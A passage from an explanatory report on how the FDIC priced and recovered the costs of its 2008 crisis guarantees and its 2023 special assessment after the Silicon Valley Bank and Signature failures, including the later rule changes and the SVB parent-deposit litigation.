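Citigroup issued the most guaranteed debt, $176 billion, followed by General Electric Capital and Bank of America with about $131 billion each. Together, the three issued about 71 percent of the $618 billion total. Much of the debt was short-term, so the amount outstanding at any one time peaked at almost $350 billion. General Electric Capital was mainly a lender, and the FDIC admitted it only after its industrial parent, General Electric, agreed to cover any loss.

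The deposit guarantee had far more users. More than 7,100 banks and savings institutions, or 86 percent of those the FDIC insured, stayed in it at the start. It covered more than $800 billion at its peak and lasted until the end of 2010.

| Guarantee | Fees | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New debt | $10.4 billion | $153 million | $10.2 billion surplus |
| Business checking accounts | $1.2 billion | About $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion deficit |

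Six issuers defaulted on guaranteed debt. The deposit guarantee lost money because many participating banks failed, and five of those failures caused about half the loss. The FDIC estimated this loss at $1.5 billion as of the end of 2016, when it was still winding up some of the banks.

Adverse selection may have added to the deficit on deposits. When the FDIC extended that guarantee into 2010, it raised the fee from 10 basis points to 15, 20 or 25, depending on the bank's risk. About 93 percent of participants stayed, but banks with more than $10 billion in assets left at a much higher rate than smaller ones. This would be expected if the strongest banks no longer needed the guarantee. However, many small banks were failing anyway, so the figures don't show how much of the deficit came from the change in membership.

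The surplus went into the Deposit Insurance Fund, which was badly short of money in 2009. Krimminger puts the net amount at about $9.3 billion, less than the $9.9 billion that the table implies. The lower figure would be consistent with losses of about $2.1 billion on the deposit guarantee. The most likely explanation is timing, because the FDIC's loss estimates from the end of 2016 differ from those it reported when the guarantee ended.

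The FDIC at first kept the original fees in a separate account in case it needed them to cover defaults, but it paid the 2009 surcharges directly into the Fund. The extra money benefited all insured banks, including those that had left the program, because their premiums would otherwise have had to cover more of the cost of bank failures.

### Did the program make a profit?

The 2008 program clearly made money in cash terms, but a guarantee can make money and still be a subsidy if it is sold below the market price. Suppose an insurer covers a house for $500 when every competitor would charge $1,500, and the house does not burn down. The insurer has made $500, but the owner has still received a subsidy of $1,000. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) said that taxpayers would "likely profit" from the government's crisis guarantees but that these carried "enormous risk."

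To measure the subsidy, Viral Acharya and Rangarajan Sundaram in 2009 estimated a fair fee from the price of three-year credit default swaps in November 2008. For the American banks in their sample, the fair fee was 255.4 basis points a year, compared with the FDIC's original fee of 75. For British banks, it was 109.6 basis points, and the government charged an average of 133.7. Even after the later change, the American fees would still have been below the estimate. At 255.4 basis points, the guarantee on the $1 billion two-year note would have cost about $51 million instead of $20 million.

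The Congressional Oversight Panel compared the interest that firms paid on guaranteed debt with what they would have paid without the guarantee. It did this in two ways:

- **New debt.** Firms paid an average of 2.37 percent on about $304 billion of guaranteed debt, and 3.9 percent on $7.1 billion of similar debt that they issued without the guarantee. The difference saved them about $13.4 billion over the life of the debt.
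- **Debt already trading.** The ten largest issuers had sold $276 billion of guaranteed debt. On the days they issued it, investors were trading the same firms' older, unguaranteed debt at prices that implied an average interest rate of 5.9 percent. By this measure the guarantee saved them $28.9 billion.

The firms had paid the FDIC $9.6 billion in fees by then. Subtracting those fees leaves a subsidy of between about $4 billion and $19 billion. The true range is probably somewhat higher, because the fees include payments for short-term debt that the estimates leave out.

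Neither estimate is very precise. The first relies on only three cases where one firm had issued comparable debt both with and without the guarantee. Firms that could borrow without a guarantee were probably among the strongest, so this method may understate what the others saved. The second covers the major issuers better, but some of its prices reflect extreme distress. GMAC, a car lender from which investors were demanding 17.1 percent, accounts for $3.8 billion of the estimated saving, although it issued only $7.4 billion of the debt.

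Aviram Levy and Andrea Zaghini later reached a similar result, estimating that six large American firms saved almost $20 billion on about $185 billion of guaranteed debt. According to the FDIC's history, the fee on this debt would have been less than $2 billion even at the highest basic rate, but that figure covers only one year. If the debt lasted 2.8 years on average, like that of the ten largest issuers, the fee would have been about $5 billion, still only about a quarter of what the firms saved.

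These estimates measure how much the firms gained, which may be more than the guarantee cost the government. Interest rates in a panic reflect investors' urgent need for cash as well as the chance of default. The US government could still borrow easily, so it did not need the same compensation for guaranteeing the firms' debt. The guarantee also made default less likely, because a sound bank that can replace its old debt has no reason to default. A 2017 study by Jeffrey Black and colleagues found that the program reduced default risk among the firms that used it.

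The program's low losses do not prove that the risk was small. Citigroup had issued about $65 billion of guaranteed debt with a term of a year or more. If it had defaulted on all of it and the FDIC had recovered 80 cents on the dollar, the FDIC would have lost about $13 billion, more than all the fees from the debt guarantee. Citigroup survived with $45 billion of capital from the Treasury and a separate government guarantee on about $301 billion of its assets. The debt guarantee's good results depended partly on these other rescues, which put public money at risk.

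The FDIC knew that it was charging less than the market price, and one reason it gave for the 2009 surcharges was to "reduce the subsidy." The subsidy was largely deliberate, since a guarantee at the panic price would have done little to make borrowing affordable. The program recovered its losses from the firms that used it, as officials had promised, but those firms paid less than the guarantee was worth.

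### The levy behind the fees

If the fees had fallen short, insured banks would have paid a special assessment. According to the FDIC's history, holding companies and other participants that were not insured banks would not have paid, although they had issued much of the debt. Citigroup's bank, for example, had issued only $33 billion of the group's $176 billion. The current statute would let the FDIC charge holding companies too, if the Treasury agreed.

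If Citigroup had defaulted and added $13 billion to the FDIC's actual losses from the program, the total would have been about $14.6 billion, against $11.6 billion in fees from the two guarantees. Insured banks would have owed the remaining $3 billion, probably while still recovering from the crisis. Even small banks that had left the program because they never issued debt would have had to help pay.

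The banks that left were therefore still insuring the program, and at first they received nothing for it. The 2009 surcharges were partly meant to compensate them, so the money went directly into the Deposit Insurance Fund. By then, firms had issued much of the debt without paying a surcharge.

An important advantage of a levy on everyone is that insured banks cannot easily escape it, whereas firms can leave a voluntary program when they no longer need it. Investors also had less reason to worry that the fees would fall short, especially since the FDIC's promise had the full backing of the US government. But the levy can be unfair even if it recovers every dollar, because the firms setting aside money for the risk may not be the ones that benefit.

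The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed this arrangement for any future guarantee of bank debt. Participants alone would pay the fees and any further assessments, and any surplus would go to the Treasury instead of the Deposit Insurance Fund. This is fairer to banks that stay out, but makes joining less attractive to sound firms, because they might have to pay for the defaults of weaker ones. The Act also requires Congress to approve the program by joint resolution before the FDIC can issue any guarantees, and it rules out a repeat of the deposit guarantee. In 2008, officials turned to the FDIC because they did not expect Congress to vote for more money in time.

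## Setting the bill and dividing it among firms: the 2023 special assessment

The FDIC charged no fee when it protected every depositor of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023, so it had to recover the cost afterwards. This meant working out how much of the loss came from the extra protection and dividing that amount among the surviving banks. The FDIC had no example to copy, because no previous use of the systemic risk exception had required a special assessment, as Hsu noted in *Statement by Michael J. Hsu* (2023). Hsu was then acting head of the agency that supervises national banks and voted on the plan as a member of the FDIC's Board.

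The FDIC proposed a formula in May 2023 and received 312 comment letters. In November the Board voted three to two to adopt it almost unchanged, according to bankregblog's *FDIC Finalizes Special Assessment*.

### The cost of the extra protection

The FDIC estimated how much each failure would cost the Deposit Insurance Fund. It then multiplied that loss by the share of the bank's deposits that were uninsured when the bank failed, as it explained in the Federal Register.

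| Bank | Estimated loss | Uninsured share of deposits | Amount to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $17.8 billion | 88% | $15.7 billion |
| Signature Bank | $0.9 billion | 67% | $0.6 billion |
| Both | $18.7 billion | | $16.3 billion |

The fictional Alder Bank shows why this works. Its failure cost the Fund $2 billion, and 60 percent of its deposits were uninsured. Sixty percent of $2 billion is $1.2 billion, which is what the uninsured depositors would have lost without the exception.

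The two figures match only because insured and uninsured deposits rank equally in a receivership, so every dollar of deposits at Alder would have lost 20 cents. If the law ranked insured deposits first, the FDIC would have recovered its $4 billion claim in full from Alder's $8 billion of assets, and the exception would have caused the entire $2 billion loss. If the law ranked uninsured deposits first, their owners would have received all $6 billion, and the Fund would have lost $2 billion with or without the exception. Banks would still have paid $1.2 billion under the percentage method, even though the exception added nothing to the Fund's loss.

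The method also assumes that lower-ranking claims are worthless, so the whole loss falls on depositors and the Fund. This was reasonable in 2023 because the two banks' shareholders and unsecured creditors lost their money (Chopra 2023, *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*).

Another assumption, that the failed banks' assets would have sold for as much without the exception, is harder to check. If Alder's business customers had lost part of their deposits, some might have defaulted on their loans from Alder. If the sales had then raised only $7.5 billion, the Fund would have lost $1 billion even without protecting uninsured depositors, and the exception would have added $1 billion to its losses instead of $1.2 billion.

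The amount to recover depends on both the total loss and how it is split between the two banks. Between May and November 2023, the FDIC raised its loss estimate for Silicon Valley Bank from $16.1 billion to $17.8 billion and cut its estimate for Signature from $2.4 billion to $0.9 billion. The total loss rose by only $0.2 billion, but the amount to recover rose by $0.5 billion because more of the loss now came from Silicon Valley Bank, which had the higher uninsured share. The FDIC has since revised its estimates again.

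The remaining $2.4 billion is what the two failures would have cost the Fund even without the exception. One commenter wanted the special assessment to recover this as well, but the FDIC replied that the statute covers only the loss from using the exception. The Fund therefore bore the $2.4 billion, as it did the loss from First Republic Bank, which failed in May 2023. Small banks that paid no special assessment still helped pay for that spring's failures through their regular premiums.

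### From the loss to one bank's bill

The FDIC divided the $16.3 billion according to the uninsured deposits that banks had reported for December 31, 2022. It subtracted $5 billion from each banking organization's total, where an organization is either a holding company with all its banks or a bank with no holding company. This left an assessment base of $6.0 trillion.

Dividing $16.3 billion by $6.0 trillion gives about 27 basis points. The FDIC spread this over eight quarterly payments of 3.36 basis points each, which would bring in about $2 billion a quarter.

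A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would pay on $100 billion of them. At 3.36 basis points, it would owe $33.6 million a quarter, or $268.8 million over the eight quarters.

The FDIC subtracts the $5 billion only once per organization so that a group doesn't pay less because it owns several banks. It gave the example of a group whose three banks hold $50 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion of uninsured deposits. The banks share the deduction in proportion to those deposits, so the group pays on $95 billion and owes about $255 million. If each bank had its own $5 billion deduction, the group would pay on $85 billion and save about $27 million.

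The FDIC estimated that 114 organizations would pay. The 48 with more than $50 billion in assets held 74.5 percent of the industry's assets and would pay 95.3 percent of the bill. The other 66 had between $5 billion and $50 billion in assets and would pay 4.7 percent. No organization with less than $5 billion in assets would pay.

### Benefit, risk and ability to pay

A government can justify charging a firm on the grounds that it benefited from the rescue, created risk, or can afford to pay. The firm's bill can vary greatly depending on which of these reasons the government uses.

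Three hypothetical banks survive a panic. Birch Bank has $105 billion of uninsured deposits, careful managers and modest profits. Cedar Bank has $25 billion of uninsured deposits and holds long-term bonds that have lost much of their value. Dogwood Bank earns the highest profits but has only $5 billion of uninsured deposits.

If the government charges for benefit, Birch probably pays the most, because it had the most deposits at risk of a run. If it charges for risk, the case for charging Cedar is strongest. If it charges according to ability to pay, Dogwood pays the most. Under the 2023 formula, Birch would owe $268.8 million, Cedar would owe $53.8 million, and Dogwood would owe nothing.

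The FDIC justified its formula mainly by who had benefited from the rescue, which the statute required it to consider. Hsu called it "intuitive, simple, and fair" to charge banks more if they had more uninsured deposits, since the rescue had prevented runs at other banks. Chopra, who also sat on the FDIC's Board, said that large banks had overwhelmingly benefited, but he also made a separate argument that the bill was small compared with the $540 billion the industry had earned in two years.

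The ICBA, the community banks' trade group, appealed to both benefit and fault. Its statement, quoted in *AFR's Banking Crisis of '23 Brief*, called large banks the chief beneficiaries and blamed the losses on the "miscalculations and speculative practices of large financial institutions." Fault is a good reason to charge Silicon Valley Bank but a weak reason to charge another large bank that managed its risks well.

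### Uninsured deposits or total assets

Some commenters wanted the FDIC to use total assets, total deposits or the base for banks' regular premiums, which is roughly a bank's total assets minus its shareholders' capital. The regular base is much larger than total uninsured deposits, so the rate would have been only 3.97 basis points a year for two years. With a $5 billion deduction, it would have been 4.84 basis points.

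At 3.97 basis points, any bank with a regular base of $200 billion would have owed about $159 million. Under the actual rule, such a bank would have owed $268.8 million if it had $105 billion of uninsured deposits, and $53.8 million if it had $25 billion. The choice of base therefore greatly affects how the bill is divided among banks of the same size that raise their money differently.

The FDIC rejected the regular base partly because small banks could have owed significant amounts even if they hardly relied on uninsured deposits. Custody banks, which hold securities and cash for investors, have very large uninsured deposits, but the regular base would have undercharged them because it leaves out some of their assets.

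Later evidence supports the FDIC's view that uninsured deposits were the ones likely to run. According to Banking Dive, a 2026 FDIC study of the three large banks that failed in spring 2023 found that depositors with substantial uninsured funds were much more likely to withdraw, while fully insured depositors generally stayed.

In *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023*, Federal Reserve economists Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende (2024) found a similar pattern across the industry. They used confidential weekly reports from banks holding about 80 percent of the industry's assets. Where the uninsured share of a bank's deposits was 17 percentage points higher, its total deposits typically grew 0.36 percentage points more slowly in the week ending March 15 and 0.48 points more slowly the week after.

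This finding concerns the uninsured share of a bank's deposits, but the FDIC based its charge on the dollar amount. A giant bank's uninsured deposits can be huge in dollars but only a moderate share of its funding. The FDIC considered using the share instead, but found that a small bank and a giant one with the same share would then owe similar dollar amounts. It could have avoided this by keeping the dollar amount as the base and charging a higher rate to banks with a higher uninsured share, but this option was not among the six alternatives it published.

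Others objected that the formula ignored risk. The head of the American Bankers Association said that uninsured deposits alone are not "a proxy for risk," according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023). One commenter wanted the rate to reflect each bank's capital and exposure to rising interest rates.

These would be strong objections to a charge for risk, but a charge for benefit only needs to identify the banks that the rescue protected. Caglio and her colleagues found that, after allowing for other differences between banks, those with larger unrealized losses on their securities did not lose noticeably more deposits in the worst weeks. Adding those losses to the formula might have rewarded careful banks, but it probably would not have made the formula better at measuring exposure to the run.

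### A date before the run

By the time the FDIC proposed the assessment, many deposits had moved. Thirteen commenters, including members of Congress and two trade associations, wanted the FDIC to use a later date than December 31, 2022. Some argued that mid-sized and regional banks should not pay for uninsured deposits that had since left or become insured.

For example, if two banks each had $105 billion of uninsured deposits in December and $20 billion then moved from one to the other, both would still owe $268.8 million under the December date. If the date were after the run and the rate were the same, the bank that lost deposits would owe about $215 million and the bank that gained them about $323 million.

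The FDIC kept December because it thought those figures best showed how vulnerable each bank would have been without the rescue. This fits the benefit argument well, because the second bank gained $20 billion in deposits from the run, and the rescue was meant to stop deposits from moving like that. Charging the bank more for them would have taxed a benefit of the panic rather than the rescue.

The Financial Services Forum, which represents eight of the largest American banks, also preferred December. In *Special Assessments Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023), it argued that a later date would distort the base by including deposits moved in the flight to safety. A later date would also have increased the share paid by the banks that received those deposits.

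Like the IMF staff's backward-looking charge, the December 2022 date also kept banks from reducing their bills by turning away large depositors. The FDIC considered basing half the assessment on deposits at the end of 2022 and half on deposits at the end of 2023, which would have given banks a reason to turn large depositors away. Three commenters worried that any charge on uninsured deposits would discourage banks from holding them. That could still happen if banks expect the next special assessment to use the same base.

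Banks could no longer change their deposits for December 2022, but many revised the figures they had reported, sometimes sharply downward, according to bankregblog. Some of the revisions were legitimate, but in other cases banks had wrongly left out deposits that were backed by collateral or that came from companies in the same group.

The loss and rate in the FDIC's proposal imply a base of about $6.3 trillion. The fall to $6.0 trillion accounts for roughly half of the increase in the yearly rate, from 12.5 to 13.4 basis points. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits that had not revised its own figures would have owed about $10 million more because of other banks' revisions. The FDIC began reviewing how banks had calculated their figures and had the power to correct their bills.

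### Sparing small banks without a cliff

The FDIC could have exempted small banks by charging only those above a certain size, but it rejected this because of what it called a "cliff effect." With a threshold of $50 billion in assets, a bank just above the line with $20 billion of uninsured deposits would owe about $54 million at the rule's rate, while a bank just below it with the same deposits would owe nothing. Under the actual rule, each bank pays on $15 billion of those deposits and owes about $40 million.

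The deduction also lowers the average rate for smaller payers. Over the two years, a bank with $10 billion of uninsured deposits pays 13.4 basis points on the full amount, while a bank with $105 billion pays 25.6.

The assessment falls more heavily on the largest banks mainly because it leaves out small ones. Uninsured deposits funded an average of 35.1 percent of assets at organizations with more than $250 billion in assets, compared with 27.9 percent at those with $1 billion to $5 billion, a moderate difference. If the 114 payers had split the bill in proportion to their assets, the 48 largest would have paid about 92 percent. The rest of the formula raised their share only to 95.3 percent.

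It is less clear whether small banks deserved the exemption. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large and regional banks, objected in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Special Assessments Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) that the formula excluded about 97 percent of insured banks. It pointed out that the law requires the FDIC to consider all types of entities that benefited, while the FDIC had charged only those it believed had benefited most. Officials had also said at the time that they were protecting the whole banking system.

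The FDIC's figures give this objection some support, because banks in every size group lost uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023. If small banks gained anything from the rescue, a charge based strictly on benefit would have included them at some low rate. The FDIC considered charging all reported uninsured deposits without a deduction, which would have brought in nearly every bank with at least $1 billion in assets. Smaller banks did not have to report their uninsured deposits.

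Hsu also justified the exemption as a way to support a diverse banking system by keeping costs low for community banks. This is a legitimate aim, but it has little to do with how much those banks gained. The dispute continued after the rule took effect, and in 2024 the Bank Policy Institute asked the FDIC's inspector general to investigate the assessment, according to Independent Banker's *Megabank group urges IG to investigate community bank assessment exemption*.

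The exemption fits even less well with charging for risk. A bank could depend on uninsured deposits as heavily as Silicon Valley Bank did and pay nothing if it had no more than $5 billion of them. The Bank Policy Institute gave the example of Silvergate Bank, which announced that it was closing days before Silicon Valley Bank failed and would have been exempt if it had stayed open.

The rule also excluded the uninsured deposits of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic. Otherwise, the banks that bought their businesses might have had to pay the assessment on those deposits, and the FDIC did not want to discourage anyone from buying a failing bank. The practical reasoning is sound, but it means the banks whose failures did most to spread the panic contributed nothing.

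### Deposits that banks wanted to leave out

Many banks accepted uninsured deposits as the base for the assessment but argued that their own uninsured depositors were unlikely to run. Twenty-five commenters asked the FDIC to exclude deposits backed by collateral or treat them differently. State and local governments often require a bank to back their deposits with assets they can claim if the bank fails, so a government with good collateral has less reason to join a run.

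The FDIC replied that collateral might lose value in a crisis, so it does not remove the risk of a run. The agency also had figures only for collateralized deposits from state and local governments, and thought it unfair to exclude these while charging for other collateralized deposits.

Its other argument was that collateral can increase the Fund's losses. If $1 billion of Alder's uninsured deposits were backed by collateral, their owners would be repaid in full. That would leave $7 billion to cover $9 billion of other deposits, and the FDIC's loss on insured deposits would rise from $0.8 billion to about $0.89 billion. This is a good reason to charge a bank for risk, but it does not show that a bank with collateralized deposits gained more from the rescue.

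Three custody banks also asked for an adjustment. Among other things, they suggested excluding 75 percent of their "operational deposits," the cash that clients keep at a bank for tasks such as paying staff or settling securities trades. Clients cannot easily move this money without also moving the service. The FDIC answered that clients would probably still reduce these balances if their bank got into trouble.

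The custody banks had the stronger argument. According to the Financial Services Forum, federal rules on how much cash large banks must hold assume that 25 percent of uninsured operational deposits would leave in a crisis, compared with 40 to 100 percent of other uninsured deposits from businesses and institutions. Because the FDIC helped write those rules, it could have used the same figures to set different special assessment rates for the two kinds of deposits.

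Another twelve commenters wanted deposits from companies in the same banking group to be excluded or treated differently. They argued that a parent company is unlikely to join a run on its own bank, and that the formula could count some money twice. If a customer deposits $1 billion in one bank and that bank places the money in a sister bank, both might report it as uninsured. The FDIC said it had no clear evidence that such deposits were more stable, and that it could not accurately identify them from banks' existing reports.

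The FDIC had to raise the same $16.3 billion whatever it excluded, and this shaped all these answers. Leaving out $600 billion of the $6.0 trillion base, for example, would have raised the rate on all other deposits by about 11 percent. This makes it sensible to demand good evidence for an exclusion, but it does not make a single rate fair if some deposits were much less likely to be withdrawn in a run.

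### Did the largest banks benefit?

The eight banks in the Financial Services Forum expected to pay about 60 percent of the assessment. They said they had not benefited from the rescue, because customers had generally moved money to them after Silicon Valley Bank failed. They had also supplied most of the $30 billion that a group of large banks deposited in First Republic to steady it.

The FDIC's vice chairman agreed with much of this but voted against the proposal. In *Statement of Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Special Assessment*, Hill (2023) argued that the banks with the largest outflows had generally benefited most. He wrote that the five banks that would pay the most relative to their regular premiums would together pay nearly half of the assessment, and that all five had received deposits immediately after the failure.

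The FDIC answered with figures on how uninsured deposits changed between the end of December and the end of March. Across the industry, they fell by about 8 percent. At the eight largest banks they fell by an average of 2.1 percent. Two of the eight gained 2.0 and 2.6 percent, while the other six lost uninsured deposits, including one that lost nearly 17 percent. The declines were most severe and widespread at banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets.

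These figures weaken the claim that the largest banks only gained deposits, but they cover a whole quarter, and the run did not begin until the second week of March. Customers may have moved some of the money before then to earn more interest elsewhere.

Caglio and her colleagues separate the run from the rest of the quarter. In the week ending March 15, deposits at banks with at least $250 billion in assets grew about 3 percentage points faster than at banks with less than $100 billion. Over the whole of March, uninsured deposits grew about 4 points faster at the eight largest banks than at other banks with at least $100 billion, while insured deposits grew about 3 points more slowly. This difference suggests customers were moving money because they feared losing it.

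*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used interbank payments to identify runs on 22 banks in March 2023. It also found that large depositors moved their money to the largest banks or out of the banking system altogether. The largest banks were therefore right that the panic had brought them deposits.

But the Forum overstated its case when it said that these deposits came solely because of its members' observable strength. Large banks still grew faster after Caglio and her colleagues accounted for capital, unrealized losses and reliance on uninsured deposits, and these banks had not clearly raised interest rates to attract the money. The economists concluded that stricter regulation and a belief that the government would rescue the largest banks had probably contributed.

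More importantly, a bank that received deposits during a panic may still have gained from ending it. Measuring the benefit would require knowing what would have happened without the rescue. The largest banks might have received even more deposits, in which case the rescue deprived them of business. Or the panic might have spread to them, and widespread bank failures might have caused their borrowers to default.

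The timing of withdrawals does not settle how much protecting uninsured depositors calmed the runs either. The FDIC saw withdrawals slow significantly at certain banks after the government announced the rescue on Sunday, March 12, and took this as evidence that it had worked. But 19 of the 22 banks had a run on Monday, according to a presentation by Cipriani, so the announcement did not calm depositors at once. The Federal Reserve also announced a new lending program for banks that Sunday, which may explain some of the later calm.

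The evidence makes it likely that the largest banks gained less per dollar of uninsured deposits than regional banks did, though they probably gained something. If so, the formula ranked Birch and Cedar correctly by how much they had at stake, but it should have charged a lower rate to banks that depositors regarded as safe. The FDIC never estimated how much those banks had gained, so the Bank Policy Institute was right to complain that the FDIC's claim about who benefited most needed more analysis.

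### Affordability and the payment schedule

A formula that charged regional banks more would have matched charges to benefits more closely, but it would have sent the largest bills to banks that had just survived a run. To check whether its own formula was affordable, the FDIC compared each organization's total bill, spread over eight payments, with its pre-tax profits. On average, the total equaled 20.4 percent of one quarter's profits. No payer would fall below the minimum capital requirement that the FDIC tested.

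Among the 111 profitable banking organizations the FDIC studied, 25 would owe less than 5 percent of a quarter's profits and 15 would owe more than 30 percent. Two organizations that were losing money also had to pay. If the FDIC had divided the bill by ability to pay, each bank would have owed a similar percentage of its profits.

The FDIC took affordability into account mainly by spreading the payments over two years. It considered collecting the full $16.3 billion in June 2024, but decided this would take too much cash from banks at once. The bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would have had to pay $268.8 million in one quarter instead of $33.6 million each quarter.

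## Collecting the money and correcting the bill

The November 2023 formula divided the loss among banks before anyone knew how large it would be. The FDIC will know the final figure only when it ends the two receiverships, "likely many years in the future," according to its then acting chairman in *Interim Final Rule to Amend Special Assessment Collection* (Hill, 2025). The FDIC began collecting in June 2024 using an estimate, and has had to correct the bill since.

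### An estimate that rose and fell

| Date | Estimated loss to recover |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | $15.8 billion |
| November 2023 | $16.3 billion |
| December 2023 | About $20.5 billion |
| March 2024 | $19.2 billion |
| September 2025 | $16.7 billion |

Gentry (2025), the FDIC's chief financial officer, reported in *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* that the agency had cut the amount it expected to recover by $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2.5 billion in 2025. Adding both cuts back to $16.7 billion gives an estimate of $20.5 billion for December 2023. The estimate therefore rose by about a quarter within weeks of the Board's vote, then lost most of that increase over the next two years.

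The FDIC revises its estimates as it sells the failed banks' assets, settles their debts and pays the costs of the receiverships. Some assets remain unsold, so part of the estimate is a forecast of what they will bring in. Hill attributed the most recent fall in the estimate to better results from some of these assets and a better forecast for them. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, the FDIC lowered its expected losses on all bank failures by a net $2.8 billion (Gentry, 2025, *Third Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*).

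The November 2023 estimate turned out to be closer to the latest one than the estimates in between, but the FDIC could not have known that in advance. If it had collected $20.5 billion in one payment at the start of 2024, it would have taken $3.8 billion more than it now thinks it needs. Under its rules at the time, banks would not have got the excess back.

### Eight payments

The FDIC collected the money in eight quarterly payments, the first due on June 28, 2024, and the last on March 30, 2026. It billed banks when it billed them for their regular premiums, and told them of any change in the estimated loss. The FDIC explained in the Federal Register (2025) that instalments eased the strain on banks' cash and made it less likely that it would collect too much.

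The original rule let the FDIC stop early if it had collected enough, or continue past the eighth payment if it had not. At first, the FDIC seemed likely to need more than eight payments. They averaged about $2.1 billion, so eight would raise $16.9 billion. With a loss of $19.2 billion, banks would have owed another $2.3 billion, requiring a ninth full payment and a small tenth one.

A bank pays the levy in instalments but records the expense all at once. American accounting rules require a firm to record a loss as soon as it is probable and the firm can reasonably estimate the amount. Once the Board adopted the formula in November 2023, most banks could work out what they would owe. Birch Bank, the fictional bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits, would normally have recorded its whole $268.8 million bill as an expense before the end of that year. It would have paid the first $33.6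 million about six months later.

Banks then had to adjust the expense whenever the FDIC told them the total had changed. Birch's share of the assessment is about 1.6 percent, so the $2.5 billion cut in 2025 would have added about $40 million to its pre-tax profit that year, although it received no cash.

Prepayment let banks record their premiums gradually in 2009, but a special assessment pays for a loss that has already happened, so banks get no future insurance to record as an asset. Collecting it in advance would have taken their cash early without helping their reported profits.

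In its own accounts, the FDIC recorded the special assessment as income in 2023, before it had received any of the money, because the banks were legally bound to pay. The Deposit Insurance Fund's balance fell by $6.4 billion that year, and would have fallen by about $27 billion without the $20.5 billion the FDIC expected to collect.

### Should the FDIC have waited?

Bankers asked the FDIC to delay collection, which the statute would have allowed. Later estimates give their request some support, because banks that paid in 2024 were paying toward an estimated loss that the FDIC has since lowered by billions of dollars.

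But the Fund had already paid the depositors in 2023, and the rule lets banks repay it over two years without interest. At the end of 2025 the Fund was earning about 3.9 percent on its investments. At that rate, waiting another year for the full $16.7 billion would cost it about $650 million. Every insured bank has a stake in the Fund, including the thousands of small banks that the FDIC exempted from the assessment, so a long delay would have made those small banks help pay for the rescue.

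Delay would also have made collection less certain, because some of the banks that owed money might have failed before paying. A later payment date would not have improved banks' reported profits, because they had to record the expense as soon as they could estimate it.

The case is stronger for delaying only the disputed part of the bill. The $16.7 billion includes $1.71 billion for a deposit that the FDIC was fighting in court not to repay. Without that deposit, the estimated loss was about $15.0 billion, and the FDIC expected to have $14.8 billion after seven payments. It could have charged almost nothing in the eighth quarter and waited for the judgment. But if it had then lost, it would have needed another charge to raise most of the $1.71 billion. The FDIC chose instead to collect the money and promise to return any excess.

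### The last payment and the December 2025 rule

By late 2025 the FDIC projected that a full eighth payment would raise about $250 million too much. The original rule required it to keep charging 3.36 basis points until it had recovered the whole estimated loss. In December 2025 the Board changed the rule and cut the rate for the eighth payment to 2.97 basis points. The payment fell from $2.1 billion to $1.9 billion, which brought the expected total to $16.7 billion. Birch's last payment would have been $29.7 million instead of $33.6 million.

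The FDIC put the change into effect immediately and asked for comments afterwards, so that banks would know in time what they owed. It estimated that banks would earn between $9.5 million and $13.7 million a year on the money they kept.

The more important change was to what happens after the eighth payment. Until then, as Hill pointed out, banks would have had to pay extra if the FDIC had collected too little but would have got nothing back if it had collected too much. An agency working under such a rule has little reason to avoid overcharging. The new rule requires the FDIC to compare the total it has collected with the loss at two points:

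1. **When the lawsuit over the $1.71 billion deposit is finally over.** If the FDIC has collected more than the estimated loss at that time, it returns the excess through offsets, which are reductions in banks' regular premiums. If it has collected too little, it does nothing yet.
2. **When both receiverships have ended.** The FDIC then knows the actual loss. It either gives a final offset or charges a single shortfall assessment, with at least 45 days' notice.

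By law, any excess from the special assessment goes into the Deposit Insurance Fund. The FDIC can keep the excess in the Fund and still return its value to the banks that paid it through offsets, which reduce their premiums in later quarters. Each bank's offset is proportional to what it paid toward the special assessment. If the offset is larger than the bank's next premium, the rest carries over to later quarters.

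If the FDIC returns money before the receiverships end, it may have to collect more later. Suppose it gives back $1.7 billion after the lawsuit, leaving it with $15.0 billion, but the final loss is $17.0 billion. It would then have to collect $2.0 billion in a single quarter. Birch would get about $27 million in offsets and later owe a shortfall assessment of about $32 million, nearly as much as one of its original payments.

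That seems an acceptable trade-off for not holding banks' money for many years, especially as the rule provides no interest on offsets. But when the FDIC removed the extended collection period, it also dropped the option of spreading a further charge over several quarters. A large shortfall during another banking crisis could therefore be hard on the banks that had to cover it.

### The parent company's deposit

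Silicon Valley Bank belonged to a holding company, SVB Financial Group, which kept about $2 billion in accounts at the bank. The FDIC blocked that money when the bank closed. Officials had promised to protect every depositor, and the parent company was a depositor too. If the FDIC had repaid it, other banks would have covered the cost through the special assessment, in effect paying the failed bank's owner.

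The parent went bankrupt, and a trust took over its claim. In May 2025 the two sides agreed that the FDIC would owe the trust $1.71 billion unless the FDIC's defenses succeeded, according to Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*. The trust dropped its other claims, including a demand for the full deposit based on the systemic risk exception, so no court in this case had to decide whether a promise to protect every depositor covers the failed bank's own parent.

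The FDIC's main defense was setoff, which lets someone who owes a debt subtract what the other side owes them. It argued that the parent was responsible for more than $1.71 billion in damage to the bank because the officers who mismanaged the bank's investments also worked for the parent. When the trial opened, the FDIC said that the executives had "gambled" with depositors' money, while the trust accused regulators of using hindsight to criticize reasonable decisions (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*).

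Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled for the FDIC on August 28, 2026. She found three kinds of harm to the bank:

- At least $4.52 billion of losses on securities. The FDIC's expert traced these to $32.7 billion of long-term, fixed-rate securities that the bank bought in 2021 while it was breaking its own limit on interest-rate risk.
- About $636 million of losses after officers ended contracts that had protected some of the bank's securities against rising interest rates.
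- A $294 million dividend that the bank paid to its parent in December 2022, when it had too little capital for the risks it was taking.

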